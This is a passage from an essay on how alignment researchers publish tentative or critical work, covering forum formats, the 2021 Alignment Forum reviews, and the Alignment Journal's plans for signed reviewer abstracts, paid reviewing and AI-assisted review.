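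Deadlines seem to have mattered too. Five of the 14 best-received posts in 2025 appeared one to three days after the week officially ended, apparently because people were rushing to finish. One of these, about deference to funders, had the highest score of all, with 270 karma. At least two authors used obviously anonymous account names, so they evidently wanted more protection than the label gave them.

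The event provides little evidence about alignment research. Only five of the 52 titles mention AI or language models, and the most popular of those posts, about mistakes in running an AI safety student group, had 25 karma. Only one of the five was plainly a report of experiments on AI models. Before the October 2025 event, though, one user tentatively offered to write a post that would be both unfinished and dissenting, about a worldview they thought much of AI safety took for granted and rarely questioned.

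The organisers could count how many authors chose each of the three requests. If most invited unrestricted criticism, those authors probably needed a deadline more than protection. A better test would invite a random half of the users who say they have a draft, then compare how many drafts each half had published six months later. Posts that the event only shifted by a few weeks would then not affect the comparison. The organisers could also give some of the invited authors the deadline without the notice, to see which of the two led people to publish.

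### Short posts, confidence labels and laboratory notes

Draft Amnesty lasts a week, but authors can mark an idea as unfinished at any time of year. LessWrong and the EA Forum each have a section for short posts called quick takes. A quick take can be a single paragraph, and readers expect less of it than of a full post. The format suits someone who has one observation and no time to deal with every exception.

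It is hard to know how many ideas in the EA Forum's quick takes section would otherwise have stayed private. The Forum averaged 59.5 comments and quick takes a day during its 2024 fundraising season, down from 86.5 a year earlier, but these figures don't count quick takes separately. They also don't show how many quick takes would otherwise have been full posts.

Many forum authors begin with an "epistemic status", a line about how confident they are and how much work they have done. Navaie's proposed code would make a similar label compulsory for conjectures. Readers can see from the label which claims the author is prepared to defend, so a critic who refutes a conjecture hasn't shown that the author was careless. But writing "speculative" takes no effort, and if everyone does it to avoid blame, readers will start to ignore the label.

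Numerical estimates make it harder for authors to avoid accountability. An author who makes ten separate conjectures and gives each a 30% chance of being true should expect about seven to fail. Readers can eventually check the results, and an author whose estimates prove accurate may gain a good reputation even if most of her conjectures are false. This could ease the fear in Morris's model, in which a scientist hides a surprising result because she will probably look foolish. The approach works only for conjectures that someone can eventually settle, which excludes many claims about future AI systems.

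Letting authors set comment rules can give more protection than either label. LessWrong authors with enough karma can delete comments, while a Draft Amnesty author can only ask commenters to show restraint.

AI companies have their own formats for sharing early work. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes collections of small results on its website and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has posted progress updates, including negative results, on the Alignment Forum. These notes let outsiders learn about work that might never have become a paper. Teams with an established reputation can share rough work without much risk, but readers are less likely to be as patient with an independent researcher's rough note. Company staff may also need permission to publish, so an informal format doesn't help them share ideas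 their employer wants to keep secret. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the notes would otherwise have stayed private.

### The 2021 reviews

In February 2021, Shimi asked Alignment Forum users to nominate posts for detailed review (*Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*). Shimi, Collman and Perret explained in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* that they wanted a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like. They were trying to give forum posts the kind of scrutiny journals give papers.

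One of the reviewed posts asked what people could do with a trillion times as much computing power. No experiment could test this directly, but a reviewer could still say which parts of the argument needed work. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, which looked back at reviews of LessWrong posts, includes a separate assessment of the post that praised the question but called the examples "too fun for their own good" and asked for more about what the extra computing power would achieve. An author can use a comment like this without having to defend every detail.

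One reader asked whether the reviewers were getting authors' permission, and warned that public reviews could make some people uncomfortable enough to stop writing. One reviewer replied that anyone posting on an open research forum would probably value a thoughtful review, but agreed that authors should at least get advance notice. The reviewers had more or less asked permission for the first two reviews. Requiring permission protects nervous authors, but it also lets overconfident ones avoid scrutiny.

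Another user wanted authors to be able to invite harsh criticism of a post when they felt ready for it. Posts that survived would earn more trust, which would give authors a reason to ask. This reverses Draft Amnesty, because the label would mark finished work and all other posts would count as drafts.

The 2021 project does not seem to have become a permanent service, and forum users later discussed how to create one. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, the commenter who doubted that forum users would engage with technical details said that a lot would depend on who the reviewers were, how much time they spent and what they got in return. The new journal's organisers have tried to answer all three questions.

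### A journal for finished arguments

On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could now submit a paper. Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, who had introduced the project earlier in the year, manage the journal. A board of eight senior editors makes the scholarly decisions. The board includes Hadfield-Menell, who says he has never posted on LessWrong, and Kulveit, who still posts there. The journal may therefore attract academics who avoid the forums, though joining a board isn't the same as submitting work.

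The Alignment Journal's organisers think that machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term performance, and that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with alignment. Forums are fast, but the organisers call their feedback "extremely uneven", because only the most popular posts tend to get deep expert review.

The Alignment Journal's scope is narrow. Its editors say a paper's main claim should still matter without the particular AI model or dataset behind it. That claim could be a theorem, a formal framework or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Reviewers will judge whether the claims are correct, whether they improve understanding, and whether the paper is the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. The editors will usually reject benchmark papers without review, along with position essays that lack a strong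 technical or conceptual contribution.

Most early-stage ideas would fail these tests. When the organisers first described the project, a reader asked whether they would consider philosophy that was unclear even to its author but might make progress on an important question. One of the team replied that publishing work with less objective standards would be risky for a new journal, because even a slight impression of softness could hurt it. Rough speculation would therefore stay on the forums. That could work well if researchers treat the forums and the journal as stages of the same process, but if funders and employers come to value only the journal, people may spend even less time on drafts.

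The journal's scope leaves more room for finished dissent. The editors want more negative results, including refutations of published work, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. A critic who proves that a popular method can't work could publish a permanent, citable paper, which is better than a comment that readers soon forget.

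Each accepted paper will carry a second abstract, written by a reviewer. It should describe the paper's contributions and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work and who would benefit from reading it. A second abstract for CIRL could have explained that the paper offered a framework for stating problems, not a blueprint for a safe machine. That might have prevented some of the arguments that Hadfield-Menell had for a decade.

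The journal's organisers want the discussion between authors and reviewers to work like a private forum, with quick replies and few formalities, but editors will close it when it stops being useful. An author facing endless requests for clarification on LessWrong usually has no editor to end the discussion.

### When reviewers are named

Under the organisers' tentative plan, reviewers will be anonymous while they assess a paper. If the journal accepts the paper, it will publish their names by default, though they can choose whether to sign the reviewer's abstract. Naming reviewers gives them public credit, but it also gives some of them a reason to be less blunt.

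Suppose a junior reviewer finds a serious flaw in a paper by someone who may later judge her grant application. The journal will reveal her name to the author only if it accepts the paper, so she takes the greatest risk when she is the only reviewer objecting. She might soften her review, or she might argue harder for rejection to avoid exposure. The UAI trial doesn't show which is more likely, because it kept reviewers anonymous to each other and to authors.

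The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, considers the same problem in its *Policies/issues discussion*. One team member suspects that signed reviews provide good feedback but says that people seem reluctant to give less than full marks when they have to sign a numerical rating. According to the document, reviewers may also flatter powerful authors or fear punishment from them. A critical report signed by a famous reviewer could also damage an early-career author. The Alignment Journal's reviewer abstracts don't include a score, which removes one temptation to be generous.

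The organisers tested reviewer abstracts on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, and the results are somewhat reassuring. They had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording, but there was very little conflict. Of the three examples they published, the unsigned one was, if anything, milder than the two signed ones, which both included real criticism. Daniel Herrmann warned readers that a paper on decision theory relied on strong assumptions and that people hoping for new mathematics might find its proofs "anticlimactic". Rif Saurous wrote that a paper on general intelligence didn't explain its most surprising result.

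The organisers chose these examples to advertise the format, and all three papers had already been accepted. The reviewers also had instructions to avoid an overall verdict and to describe specific faults instead of calling something weak. That is good advice, since a specific fault is easier to check than an insult. But an author who can't get the wording changed may withdraw the paper. Editors will try hard to find a compromise before that happens, and a reviewer who wants to be finished may give way.

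Authors have their own reasons to be nervous. They must post a signed preprint before submitting, so reviewers will know who they are, and obscure authors won't have the protection of anonymity. The journal also lists the papers it is reviewing, so if one disappears without being published, readers can guess that the author withdrew it or the journal rejected it. More than a quarter of authors in the ICLR survey said they sometimes avoided conferences that publish rejected papers. The organisers say feedback on this decision has been more positive than negative so far, but people who dislike it may not submit.

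### Paying for attention

Paid review could help most with careful papers that nobody has read closely. On a forum, people comment on whatever interests them, so a difficult proof may get a few votes and no useful criticism. An editor can pay a suitable reviewer to spend a day on it.

The organisers expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. One possible scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that amount for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. The reviewer who writes the abstract gets another $300. A standard review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600, or $75 an hour for eight hours' work. An excellent review of the same paper, submitted two weeks early with the abstract, would earn $1,500.

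Reviewing a paper would cost about $3,000 on average, so 100 papers a year would cost about $300,000. The organisers compare the $3,000 with their estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. $3,000 is a small amount to pay for a review that finds a serious mistake before other researchers build on the result.

Payment also widens the choice of reviewers. The Unjournal's *Evaluation (refereeing)* argues that paying reviewers is fairer to people whose employers give them no credit for reviewing, and that it can attract experts who don't plan to submit anything themselves. The first group may include independent alignment researchers, and the second may include mathematicians from other fields. Many foreign students can't accept the money, and neither can most employees of government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The organisers plan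 to let them direct it to a charity, but concede that this is a weaker incentive.

Bonuses for review quality could discourage criticism if authors help decide who gets them. The organisers have suggested that editors, other reviewers or the paper's authors might judge each review. In the 20-page example, an "excellent" rating adds $500, so a reviewer who expects the authors to influence the rating has a financial reason to be pleasant. The organisers recognise that reviewers may think pay depends on being positive, and say they may change or scrap the scheme if it backfires. Leaving authors out of the decision would remove the most obvious problem.

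ODYSSEY offered less, at $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the abstract. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors afterwards. The organisers couldn't tell how much the conference deadline had sped up the first reports. When they described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the payments, so the trial is weak evidence that payment improves reviewing.

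Reviewers' attention may still be uneven. Researchers can nominate themselves to review any listed paper, which should produce keen reviewers but favours subjects that are already popular. On the day submissions opened to everyone, the Alignment Journal's homepage listed four papers that needed nine reviewers in total. The journal had found three, and two papers had none. The paper with the most reviewers was a survey of the weaknesses of methods for controlling superintelligent AI, including the assistance game, also called CIRL. One day's figures can't show whether payment will fill the gaps, but editors will have to recruit reviewers for papers that nobody volunteers to review.

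### Where AI tools could help

The Alignment Journal's organisers want to use language models first for finding suitable reviewers. A model can look for experts in fields that an editor doesn't know, and a bad suggestion does little harm because the editor can ignore it. This could particularly help unusual papers, since suitable reviewers for them may work far outside alignment.

The organisers are also developing a tool to flag possible mistakes for an editor to check before sending a paper out. If it proves reliable, the journal may return flagged papers automatically, and authors could resubmit after fixing the problems or explaining why the tool was wrong. An author who fears making a mistake in public would find a private warning from the tool much less painful than a rival's comment.

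Reviewers will also be able to read an AI-written report, but only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence their first impression. The organisers cite a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which 22,977 submissions each received one AI review without a score. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, especially finding technical errors. However, the AI reviews tended to focus on minor problems and were weak at judging novelty and significance, so they are better suited to checking finished work than to judging unusual early ideas.

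AI can also help critics write better comments. At ICLR 2025, an AI tool scanned more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews for vague comments, unprofessional language and complaints already addressed in the paper, then sent the reviewers private suggestions. About 27% of them revised their reviews, and in blind comparisons, people preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Reviewers who were offered this feedback also wrote longer and more substantive comments to authors in the discussion that followed. So it seems possible to make criticism clearer and more polite without getting less of it. A forum could offer the same help to commenters before they post, which might have prevented some of the long threads on LessWrong.

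The journal does not seem to have published any papers by early December 2026. Its organisers have promised to report how long reviews take, how much work reviewers do and how satisfied authors are. This information will not show whether reviewers hold back criticism because their names may be published. To find out, the editors could compare the faults reviewers describe in confidential reports with those that reach the published abstracts, and check whether more faults are left out when the reviewer signs.
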